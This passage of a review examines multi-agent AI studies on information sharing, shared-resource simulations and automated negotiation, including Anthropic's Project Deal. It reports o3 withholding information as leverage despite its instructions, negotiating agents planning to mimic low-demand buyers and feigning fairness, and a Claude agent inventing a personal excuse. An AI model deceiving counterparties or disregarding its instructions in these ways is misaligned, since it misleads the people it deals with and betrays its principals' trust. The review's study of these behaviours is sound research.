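| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly at the normal task, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% once software made the requests for it, so it was willing to share but bad at asking, whereas o3 could ask and submit perfectly well. A single overall score would have hidden this difference because it mixes two abilities that need not go together, which also explains why the overall scores hardly correlated with general capability.

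The results are harder to interpret when software makes the requests, because the agents still have two jobs, replying and submitting. In the normal task, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached half of the optimum. When software took over the asking, which should have made its work easier, it reached only 17% of the optimum, answered 77% of requests and left many finished tasks unsubmitted. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have lost track of so many messages. A sudden unwillingness to share is an unlikely explanation. If the number of messages did cause the drop, this condition partly measures how well an agent handles many messages at once.

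### Whether o3 meant to withhold information

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3's failure was often deliberate. Their most direct evidence comes from a field called "private thoughts", in which each agent had to explain its strategy every round. The researchers searched these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found them in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the setting had no market.

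Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent also raised the number of tasks o3 finished, from 34 to 100. Spelling out the best strategy in three short rules instead raised it to 63. Confusion about the strategy cannot fully explain the original result, because the payment helped more than the rules, even though only the rules explained what to do. o3 seems to have given more weight to its own revenue than the instructions allowed.

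Other results don't fit this account well. In the normal task, o3 answered 60% of requests, more than GPT-5-mini (45%) or DeepSeek-R1 (52%), yet both of those models finished more than twice as many tasks. o3 fell behind because its agents often didn't submit tasks after collecting all four pieces. They submitted only 45% of these tasks, while GPT-5-mini agents submitted 95%. On these figures, the o3 agents had everything they needed for roughly 77 tasks and submitted 34. An agent that doesn't submit a finished task loses its own revenue, so neither selfishness nor a wish to beat the others can explain the failure to submit. The payment for sharing also raised o3's submission rate (from 45% to 77%) much more than its reply rate (from 60% to 69%).

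The prompt is also flawed because it doesn't explain that agents keep a copy of what they send. Agents can help without losing anything only because of this rule, but the prompt that Yadav and colleagues print in their appendix uses the word "transfer" and never mentions the copy. Agents could discover it only by noticing that a piece stayed on their list after they had sent it. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense if it believed that it would lose what it sent. An agent with that belief would have held back because it misunderstood the rules. Adding a sentence about the copy to the prompt would test this explanation.

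The prompt also showed each agent a "revenue board" with everyone's earnings, which may have made the task seem like a contest. When the researchers hid the board, along with public messages and the agents' earlier notes, o3's output rose by 22%, which is within the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4, which had cooperated well, did 15% worse. So the board was probably not the main reason for o3's behavior.

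The notes are uncertain evidence of a motive because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may write a justification that had no part in its decision. Their search for key phrases would also count a note that rejects withholding information. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that o3 tended to treat requests as chances to trade, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. It doesn't establish that o3 had anything like an aim to outdo the other agents. But if all ten agents wait for a good offer, they will share little information, even if none of them wants the others to fail.

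### What such experiments can establish

Short experiments are a good way to show the effect of a change that the experimenter controls. When Tewolde and colleagues add contracts to a game and the same models start to cooperate, the contracts are the cause. The same holds for the payment and the three rules in the shared task.

Reasoning is harder to isolate, because most comparisons also change the model. When experimenters varied reasoning within one model through a built-in setting, the results differed by model. With more reasoning, Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed. o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. Reasoning can therefore make a model less cooperative, but it does not do so in general. Li and Shirado offer a conjecture about why it might. Some reasoning techniques have roots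 in programs for games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and models may carry this outlook into situations where everyone could gain. None of the four studies tested this.

The rates from such games do not predict how often a deployed agent will cooperate. GPT-4o's contributions were 96% in one game and about 20% in a similar one, and a company's instructions to a purchasing agent differ from the prompts in both games far more than those prompts differ from each other. The software in these experiments carried out every contract automatically and recorded every defection correctly, whereas in real trade the parties may disagree about whether the goods were as described.

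The shared task is closer to real use, since companies run many copies of one model on a common project. Companies could also automate requests and then replies in a trial run, which would show where their own agents fail. The trial should match the size and length of the real project. In runs of 10 rounds, o3 reached 15% of the optimum, compared with 25% in runs of 30 rounds, so part of its problem was a slow start. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% of the optimum to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from just over 40% to 20%.

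## Simulations of shared resources

Simulations of common-pool resources carry damage from one round into the next, so unlike short games, they can show whether agents would preserve a stock they will need again.

### How a renewable stock responds to heavy use

The third game used by Willis and colleagues is a common-pool resource. With four users, the stock starts at its maximum of 16 units. In each round, a restrained user takes one eighth of the current stock and a heavy user takes one quarter. Whatever remains, R, then regrows to

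R + 2R × (1 − R/16).

If all four users restrain themselves, they take 2 units each and leave 8, which regrow to 16. If all four take heavily, they empty the stock in the first round and nothing can regrow.

With one heavy user, the group leaves 6 units instead of 8, which regrow to only 13.5. The stock keeps shrinking until regrowth matches what the users take, at about 7.1 units. The heavy user then gets about 1.8 units a round, less than the 2 it would get if everybody showed restraint, and the other three get 0.9 each. With two heavy users, the group leaves only a quarter of the stock. The remainder can at most triple, so the stock shrinks by at least a quarter every round toward zero.

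In general, if a share c of the users show restraint, the group leaves c/2 of the stock. When the stock is nearly empty, the remainder roughly triples, so each round multiplies the stock by about 3c/2, which is more than 1 only if c is more than two thirds. A fuller stock regrows by less than a factor of three, so a group at or below this threshold loses stock whatever the stock's size. A group of four therefore needs at least three users who show restraint, and a group of 256 needs at least 171.

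The games in the study last 20 rounds. If every user sticks to one way of harvesting throughout, the totals per user are as follows:

| Heavy users | Stock settles at | Each heavy user's total | Each restrained user's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 46 | 23 |
| 2 | 0 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | – |

Over 20 rounds, a lone heavy user earns more than it would if everyone showed restraint, because its large early harvests outweigh the poor later ones. It would take about 50 rounds for this user to fall behind. A second heavy user that joins the first cuts its own total from 23 to 12.5. Unlike in the public goods game, then, even a selfish user should show restraint if another user is already overusing the stock.

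This check on selfishness is weaker in larger groups. Among 64 users, a single heavy user lowers the stock by less than 2% and can take 3.9 units a round indefinitely, almost double what it would get if everyone showed restraint. Up to 15 heavy users can each take more than 2 units a round, but with 22 the stock disappears. Each additional heavy user does little visible damage until the group is close to collapse.

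### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues had each language model write a complete strategy, which they turned into a short computer program, instead of asking it for a move in every round. This approach makes games with hundreds of players practical and lets a developer inspect a strategy before anyone uses it, but players cannot send each other messages. The programs received the number of other players who had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not their identities.

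The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the instructions asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using several synonyms for each, such as "opportunistic" for selfish and "benevolent" for collective. The models wrote 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in total. The researchers first let strategies from the same model play each other in groups of up to 256. They then simulated users who compared earnings and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more.

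The table shows the outcome of this copying in groups of 4 and 64. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible group total and 100% at the best. The "collective" columns give the share of users who asked for a collective strategy.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable stock | 90% | 54% | 14% | 20% |
| Public goods | 63% | 40% | 4% | 10% |
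| Threshold | 57% | 19% | 23% | 9% |

These figures come from a run in which users played 16 games before each round of copying. The results were nearly the same with four games.

The stock differs most between small and large groups, as the calculation above suggests. In small groups, overuse soon hurts the user responsible, and groups of restrained users earn far more than the rest, so others copy them. A group of 64 hardly ever ends up with only restrained users by chance.

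The 90% welfare in small groups is higher than the instructions alone can explain. If every selfish strategy had taken heavily from the stock and every collective one had shown restraint, only about 37% of randomly formed groups would have had the three restrained users they needed. Many strategies written under selfish instructions must therefore have preserved the stock. Most of them came from Gemini, whose selfish strategies accounted for 42% of all users at the end and often began by cooperating. When the researchers made users copy higher earners more readily, fewer users asked for collective strategies, but welfare rose because more users switched to Gemini. Selfish instructions can therefore do less harm than expected when the model takes the value of the stock into account.

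The first version of the study, from February 2026, did compare older models with newer ones. It included Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two older models that answer directly, alongside DeepSeek-R1 and earlier members of the Gemini and GPT families. Its abstract reports that more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first. In the stock game, unless most users had asked for collective strategies, groups using Claude, Gemini or GPT came close to the worst possible result, while those using Llama or Mistral did better.

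This result has a simpler explanation than a capability–cooperation tradeoff. An exploitative instruction does little damage if the model fails to carry it out, and Mistral's strategies were almost the same whether the instructions asked for exploitation or for the common good. Llama and Mistral also had trouble turning some of their strategies into working programs, and the researchers kept only those that worked, which probably favoured simple ones. Not all reasoning models did badly. DeepSeek-R1 produced good outcomes in the public goods game even when every user asked for exploitation. In the stock game, only Claude's collective strategies achieved the best possible result in groups of every size. The comparison suggests that newer models are better at carrying out either kind of instruction, which is a danger mainly if users ask for selfish agents or competition rewards them.

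### From a fishing village to an energy reserve

Most simulations of this type are based on GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test whether language models can govern a shared resource. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. They choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to the limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water.

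Among fifteen models, GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Most of the others never did, and small models such as Llama-3-8B exhausted the resource in the first month. Larger models did better, the opposite of what the tradeoff predicts. Models that could work out sustainable catches in separate tests also preserved the resource longer in the simulation. But with so few models, this correlation may reflect general ability rather than that particular skill.

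The four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more when agents could not talk to each other. Survival rose by an average of four months when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much the group could take before the stock would shrink. Piatti and colleagues attribute this gain to agents considering what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But the sentence also gave the agents the answer to a calculation that many models got wrong, and gave all five the same number to agree on.

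In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed conversation between the agents and computed what a well-run group could have achieved. Each of four copies of a model managed a household that generated some of its own electricity. Every household had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night. It could store power in its own battery, contribute some to a shared reserve, draw from the reserve, or switch off part of its demand. If the reserve ran short, the household bought power from the grid.

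The instructions told each agent to keep its own household's service running throughout the simulation. They mentioned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but did not ask the agents to protect it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, warns that agents may overlook sustainability entirely unless their instructions specify it. The energy study is a fair test of that situation, since a company is more likely to tell an agent to maintain service than to explain how its neighbours depend on the same battery.

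The four households together needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest. The researchers varied only how fast it regrew. When it could replace 11 kWh or more per round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at or very near a healthy level. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, the reserve was effectively empty within 24 rounds in 29 of the 30 runs. On average, Grok's groups first emptied it in round 14, Gemini's in round 17 and GPT's in round 20.

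The agents could have avoided this with a small sacrifice. To stay within 9.17 kWh, the four households needed to give up about 1.8 kWh a night between them, less than 5% of their total demand. Instead, their requests in the first half of the run averaged 4% to 48% more than the reserve could replace, depending on the model. The reserve also regrew more slowly once it fell below half. At 15 kWh it could replace only about 6.9 kWh a round, so a group that kept drawing 11 kWh drained it more than twice as fast as before.

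This made the overuse self-defeating, since the agents protected their service in the early rounds at the expense of their own service later. An empty reserve does not regrow, so the households were then short the full 11 kWh every night and had to switch off appliances or buy from the grid. For Grok's groups, ten nights without the reserve meant a shortfall of roughly 110 kWh, whereas a small cut on all 24 nights would have totaled about 44 kWh.

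To check that depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated what a planner would do if it chose one policy for all four households and counted everyone's service. The planner preserved the reserve in every condition. They also calculated what households would do if each acted purely in its own interest. These households preserved the reserve too when they valued the next round 95% as much as the current one. They ran it down only when they gave the future less weight, and at 90% the stock fell about as far as it did with the language models.

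Selfishness alone therefore cannot explain the result, because a selfish household that looked far enough ahead would have used less. However, the benchmark covers only households that follow a fixed policy, and its solution for selfish households is approximate. It also assumes an endless future, while the simulation stopped after 24 rounds. But the agents did not know when it would stop, and the draining started long before the end.

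The researchers repeated the slowest-regrowth condition with higher reasoning effort. Gemini's average shortfall below the healthy level dropped from 46% to 10%. GPT's rose from 39% to 46%, which could be chance, and Grok's stayed at 58%. As in the short games, the effect of more reasoning depended on the model. No model clearly did worse, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that reasoning itself makes agents greedier.

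### Resources that refill every round

Some shared resources have limited capacity but suffer no lasting damage from overuse. A charging station with two sockets can serve two cars today no matter how many queued yesterday, and a website strained by AI crawlers recovers once they leave. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this type of resource with seven agents that decided independently in each round whether to request access. If more agents asked than the resource could serve, those who had stayed away scored a point and those who had asked lost one. Otherwise, the scores were reversed.

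Each agent here wants to do what most of the others are not doing. This is not a social dilemma, because an agent that joins an overload is worse off for it. Suppose all the agents notice that demand was low in the last round and conclude that there will be room in the next. They all ask for the resource and overload it. Next time they may all stay away and leave it idle. The problem is worse when agents reason alike, even if each of them reasons well.

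Johnson compared five populations, from the simplest, in which agents flipped independent coins, to mixtures of different models that learned from their scores and formed groups. With seven agents and capacity for three or fewer, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads. With capacity for four or more, the two most sophisticated populations did better and overloads became rare. A similar switch occurred with 11 and 15 agents when capacity was about half the number of agents. When there was room for only one of the seven agents, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, though some of its members scored in 84% of rounds.

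The experiment does not support a claim as broad as the paper's title. Its language models were GPT-2 and others of similar size, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Johnson justifies this choice by arguing that small devices without a reliable connection would run models like these. Each model received a list of recent attendance figures and predicted the next number, without reasoning about the situation. Code outside the model turned the prediction into a probability of asking for access, adjusted each agent's tendency to follow or oppose its model's forecast, and sorted the agents into groups. Johnson wrote the rules that made the agents more sophisticated, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a language model becomes more intelligent.

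Two features of the design also shape the crossover. Johnson matched the coin-flippers to the resource by setting their probability of asking to the capacity divided by the number of agents, while the other agents never learned the capacity. Flipping coins in this way overloads the resource at similar rates when capacity is low or high, in about 32% of rounds with two places and 36% with five. The sophisticated agents started with tendencies that averaged out halfway between following and opposing the forecast. If their models made the same forecast, about half of the agents would ask for access whatever it was. Johnson reports that demand in the most sophisticated population stayed around three or four agents even when there was room for more. This causes frequent overloads with two places and few with six, but leaves two or three of the six places unused.

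The paper bases its claim about large models on a separate experiment. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave four agents a resource with two places and told them its capacity. The larger models, which included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies and the 31.25% expected from coin flips.

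The comparison between large and small models is weak, as Mori and Johnson partly acknowledge, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the researchers added randomness. In groups of three agents with one place, large models told to be cautious overloaded the resource 25% of the time, and those told to be optimistic did so 89% of the time. Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. If four agents overload two places in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper assigns 19 of the 20 agents in its four-player experiments with large models to a cluster whose members did so in 21% of rounds on average. Both figures can be right only if they describe different runs. The claim that larger models overload shared resources more often needs a controlled replication before anyone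 relies on it.

### Three causes of depletion

Overuse of a resource looks the same whatever its cause, but greater capability could make some causes more common and others rarer.

The first is selfishness, where a user understands the damage but takes too much anyway because most of the loss falls on others. The lone heavy user in the 20-round stock game is an example, and a group of 64 could contain many such users. More capable agents may be better at spotting opportunities to do this, and may also follow a selfish principal's instructions more faithfully. Quotas or payments could help, but explaining the dynamics to selfish users would not, since they already understand them.

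The second cause is a lack of foresight. The user would take less if it realised how its own use would reduce its future supply. Greater capability should help here, and GovSim's larger models did preserve the resource more often. Better information may also help. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a game of industry and war depleted the shared environment less when they could see its current state. However, success on a familiar problem does not prove foresight. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) warns that models may repeat strategies they saw in training when a simulation spells out the reward for each action. The paper's own simulation therefore makes agents discover the consequences of their harvests.

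The third is a failure to coordinate. Users may all be willing to hold back and know how much the group can take, but still be unable to settle who should take what. Willis and colleagues saw this in the first version of their threshold game. Some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies relied on a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the instructions ruled out such schedules. Other players did not know the rota, so the strategies punished them for breaking it, and groups of 16 or more did catastrophically badly. Greater capability should help when agents can talk. Without communication, more capable agents might reason so similarly that they all make the same move at once, in which case giving them a random number generator may help more than using a better model.

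Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that their experiment cannot separate limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth and failure to coordinate. Gemini's improvement suggests that its problem was planning, because the extra reasoning gave it no new information and no way to contact the others. A further test would put a single agent in charge of all four households. If it still emptied the reserve, neither selfishness nor poor coordination could be the cause. If it preserved the reserve, the researchers could tell four separate agents the sustainable amount and give each an equal quota. Agents that then knowingly exceeded their quotas would be showing the selfishness at issue in the capability–cooperation tradeoff.

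None of the simulations followed all these steps, so their results do not settle whether stronger agents are more selfish. GovSim's larger models may have saved more fish only because they could do the arithmetic, and may have been as willing as the smaller ones to take more at other agents' expense.

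## Negotiations between agents acting for people

When two agents negotiate a price, driving a hard bargain does not hurt the bargainer in the way that overfishing eventually reduces a boat's own catch, because every dollar one principal saves is a dollar the other does not earn. If stronger agents were less generous, talks might break down more often, or they might succeed on terms that favour whoever has the stronger agent.

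### Deals, shares and honesty

Suppose the owner of a bicycle would sell it for $40 or more and a buyer would pay up to $60. Any price between these limits leaves both better off, and together they gain $20 by trading. At $50 they gain $10 each. At $57 the seller gains $17 and the buyer $3. If the talks fail, neither gains anything. If the buyer's agent agreed to $65, the buyer would be $5 worse off than with no deal.

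No one can tell from the price alone whether the parties were honest. Suppose the seller's agent invents a rival offer of $55. If the buyer's agent believes it and pays $56, the trade still creates a gain of $20, but $16 of that goes to the seller. If the buyer's agent drops out because of the lie, the whole gain is lost.

### Why self-interested bargainers miss good deals

In practice, each side knows only its own limit. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $60, the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $20 or $50, and the buyer can make only one offer. Offering $50 always succeeds and gains the buyer $10. Offering $20 succeeds half the time and gains the buyer $40 when it does, an average of $20. A self-interested buyer therefore offers $20, and half the time misses a deal that would have created $10 of value. A more generous buyer would offer $50 and always trade.

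A fixed price of $55 would solve the problem in this example, since it would suit both sides every time. But the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can prevent every missed deal when each side's limit is private and nobody knows in advance whether a worthwhile deal exists. Their result applies to self-interested bargainers who can walk away and whose trade no outsider subsidises.

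But the loss can be moderate. Suppose the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best possible rules, the two sides trade only when the maximum exceeds the minimum by at least $25. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gain, because the deals they miss are those with the least to gain.

The theorem assumes bargainers who calculate perfectly. Weaker agents can also miss deals by mistake, so the theorem does not imply that stronger agents will miss more.

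### Does harder bargaining cost deals?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this by training a buyer purely for its own gain. The buyer was a version of Qwen3-30B, and it haggled over consumer products with another copy of the same model. After each deal it received a reward equal to its share of the available gain:

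(buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost).

A price of $45 for the bicycle would earn 0.75. Failed talks earned 0. Offering more than the budget ended the talks and earned −1.

At first the buyer learned to open with lower offers. Between the 12th and 20th training steps, its offers became so low that conversations ran long and the seller refused, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and the share recovered. From about the 30th step it lowered them again, but by then it had learned to keep the seller talking, and around 90% of negotiations ended in a deal. In one transcript, it opened at $10 for a product listed at $70 and bought it for $30.

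On products it had not seen in training, the finished buyer closed 92% of its negotiations and took 84% of the gain in those deals. GPT-5.4 with reasoning also closed 92% as a buyer but took only 44% of the gain, leaving much more for the seller.

The trained buyer did worse against a stronger seller. When GPT-5.4 sold, the trained buyer closed 75% of negotiations, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer's average share was 41%, against 18% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The paper gives these shares both per negotiation and per completed deal, which cannot both be right when a quarter of the talks fail. On either reading, the trained buyer's principal did better, but the seller lost more than that principal gained, so their combined gain fell by about 16 percentage points. Hard bargaining prevented some deals here, but a self-interested principal would still have chosen it. An obvious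 next experiment would be to have two such agents negotiate with each other.

The same study allows a more direct test of reasoning, because five of its untrained buyers negotiated with reasoning off and on:

| Buyer | Deals closed, off | Deals closed, on | Share of gain in deals, off | Share of gain in deals, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 92% | 43% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86% | 92% | 33% | 33% |
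| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 78% | 40% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58% | 67% | 13% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 67% | 5% | 9% |

Four of the five buyers closed more deals with reasoning than without it, and the fifth closed about as many. If the drop in contributions that Li and Shirado found carried over to bargaining, the buyers should have closed fewer deals with reasoning. Some of the improvement came from avoiding errors. Qwen3-30B exceeded its budget, which ended the talks, in 25% of negotiations without reasoning and 6% with it. The comparison is imperfect because every buyer wrote a short private plan before each message, even with reasoning off.

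Older evidence gives the pessimistic view more support. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, in negotiations over electronics, vehicles and houses. o3 bargained hardest overall, winning the largest discounts as a buyer and holding its prices very well as a seller. But as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every level of the buyer's budget, so its toughness lost sales for its own principal. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 balanced price and sales better and made the largest total profits, at least 12 times those of GPT-3.5.

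A broader test comes from Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, who ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. When nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played against themselves, the results by tier were as follows:

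| Tier | Agreements reached | Share of possible gain realised | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The stronger models created more value and stopped signing contracts that their instructions told them to reject. Almost all the loss-making contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two non-reasoning models in the study. The high agreement rates are consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because in this game both sides know that a profitable deal exists.

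Agents can also reach an agreement when a different one would have been better for both sides. Suppose a buyer mainly wants fast delivery and a seller mainly wants a high price. Both do better if each gives way on the issue that matters less to it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models could usually state what the other side wanted but seldom used this to trade one concession for another over several turns. This is a lack of skill, which greater capability may well reduce.

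### Project Deal

Most of these studies use invented owners and buyers, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used people with real belongings to sell. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, the company's model, in short interviews what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee received a budget of $100. For a week, their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without checking back with anyone.

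Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned only after answering a survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. In that market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then handed over the goods.

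In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4 deals. But this doesn't show that better agents create more trade, because an Opus agent that buys a bicycle leaves one fewer for the Haiku agents. The real market, where everyone had Opus, was no busier than the other three. The four markets closed 782 deals in all, an average of about 196 each.

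The price effects are clearer because Anthropic could compare the same item across markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This $5.55 gap overstates the disadvantage of being represented by Haiku, because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The comparison of identical items suggests that a Haiku buyer pays about $2.45 more, less than half that gap.

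Participants did not seem to notice the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. In a group this small, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. The fairness ratings are more informative, and they are plausible because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has little reason to think that another agent would have got $65.

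Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices buyers paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Participants chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models.

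The experiment has two other important limits. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and at least one told Claude that he did not want to seem like a haggler. Only the all-Opus market led to real exchanges, so nobody had to carry out a deal that Haiku made.

### Who gains from a stronger agent

Project Deal's main result agrees with earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 won bigger discounts as buyers and held prices better as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. These models are now old, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current ones.

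Liang and Xu found a similar advantage within one company's models. The table shows the buyer's share of the gain when GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini negotiated in each combination:

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Whichever side switched to GPT-5.2 received more. Pairing unequal models did not reduce the total gain, so the advantage was a transfer from one principal to the other. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

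The split also did not become more even as both sides improved. When flagship models played against themselves, the buyer received 38% of the gain with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Alibaba's previous-generation model had divided the gain almost equally. The nine models, weak and strong alike, shared the gain more evenly than perfectly rational bargainers would under economic theory.

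General capability no longer reliably predicted bargaining results when the agents came from different companies. Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the gain as a buyer against the other two flagships and kept 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Project Deal could not have revealed such differences because all its agents came from one company. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent link between size and bargaining performance across older models, with GPT-3.5 scoring slightly higher than GPT-4o. But its score rewarded buyers for getting the product they wanted as well as for a low price, so an agent could score well by agreeing readily.

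The studies' findings on instructions also seem to conflict. In Project Deal, a request for aggression hardly mattered, while in the supply contracts, the prompt line stating how much of a deal's value each side would lose with every further round mattered more than the choice of model. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers received about 67% of the gain when the prompt made them the patient side and 26% when it made the seller patient. Both agents knew both sides' rates of loss, which gave the impatient side a reason to settle. An instruction to "lowball" changes an agent's manner but gives the other side no such reason. However, when models in the supply contracts negotiated against themselves, patience, model tier and the other conditions that varied explained only about 15% of the variation in how they split the gain.

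A larger comparison suggests that total gains and inequality can rise together. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about dividing items, drafting treaties and funding shared projects. More capable models increased the joint gain but took more from weaker opponents. The gap in capability caused fewer problems in the treaty game than in the other two. An earlier thesis with the same title (2026) judged fairness in two of the games against the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In its preliminary tests with more than two parties, stronger agents sometimes extended their lead by forming coalitions.

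Stronger agents can get better deals without being more selfish. Opus was instructed to get good deals for its principal, and it did so more skilfully than Haiku. Liang and Xu varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort and found no significant change in how the gain was divided, and Zhang and colleagues also found that extra reasoning gave agents no reliable advantage. People with weaker agents can therefore lose out even if there is no capability–cooperation tradeoff.

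### Honesty behind the price

The supply contracts give buyers who expect high demand a reason to pretend they expect low demand, so that the seller asks for less. Liang and Xu used a language model to classify the agents' written reasoning and found that high-demand buyers planned to imitate low-demand ones in about 14% of their turns, compared with 1% for buyers whose demand was low. Some agents also appealed to fairness in their messages while considering only their own profit in their private notes. How often this happened depended on the developer and on whether the agent was buying or selling.

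*PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, likewise found that models differed in deception and instruction-following in ways that were not visible in the outcomes of their deals. A principal who looks only at prices could therefore choose an agent that gets good terms by lying, and not find out until a supplier complains.

Honest agents can also spread falsehoods. *Talking terms*, a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that when suppliers' agents wrongly believed that costs were high, this could benefit the suppliers but hurt retailers and reduce the total gain. A test of whether agents say what they believe would not catch this problem, because the agents are not lying.

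Agents also invent things for no apparent gain. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. This was harmless between colleagues arranging an outing with a dog, but an invented fact about a product's condition would not be.

### Baseline agents and matched opponents

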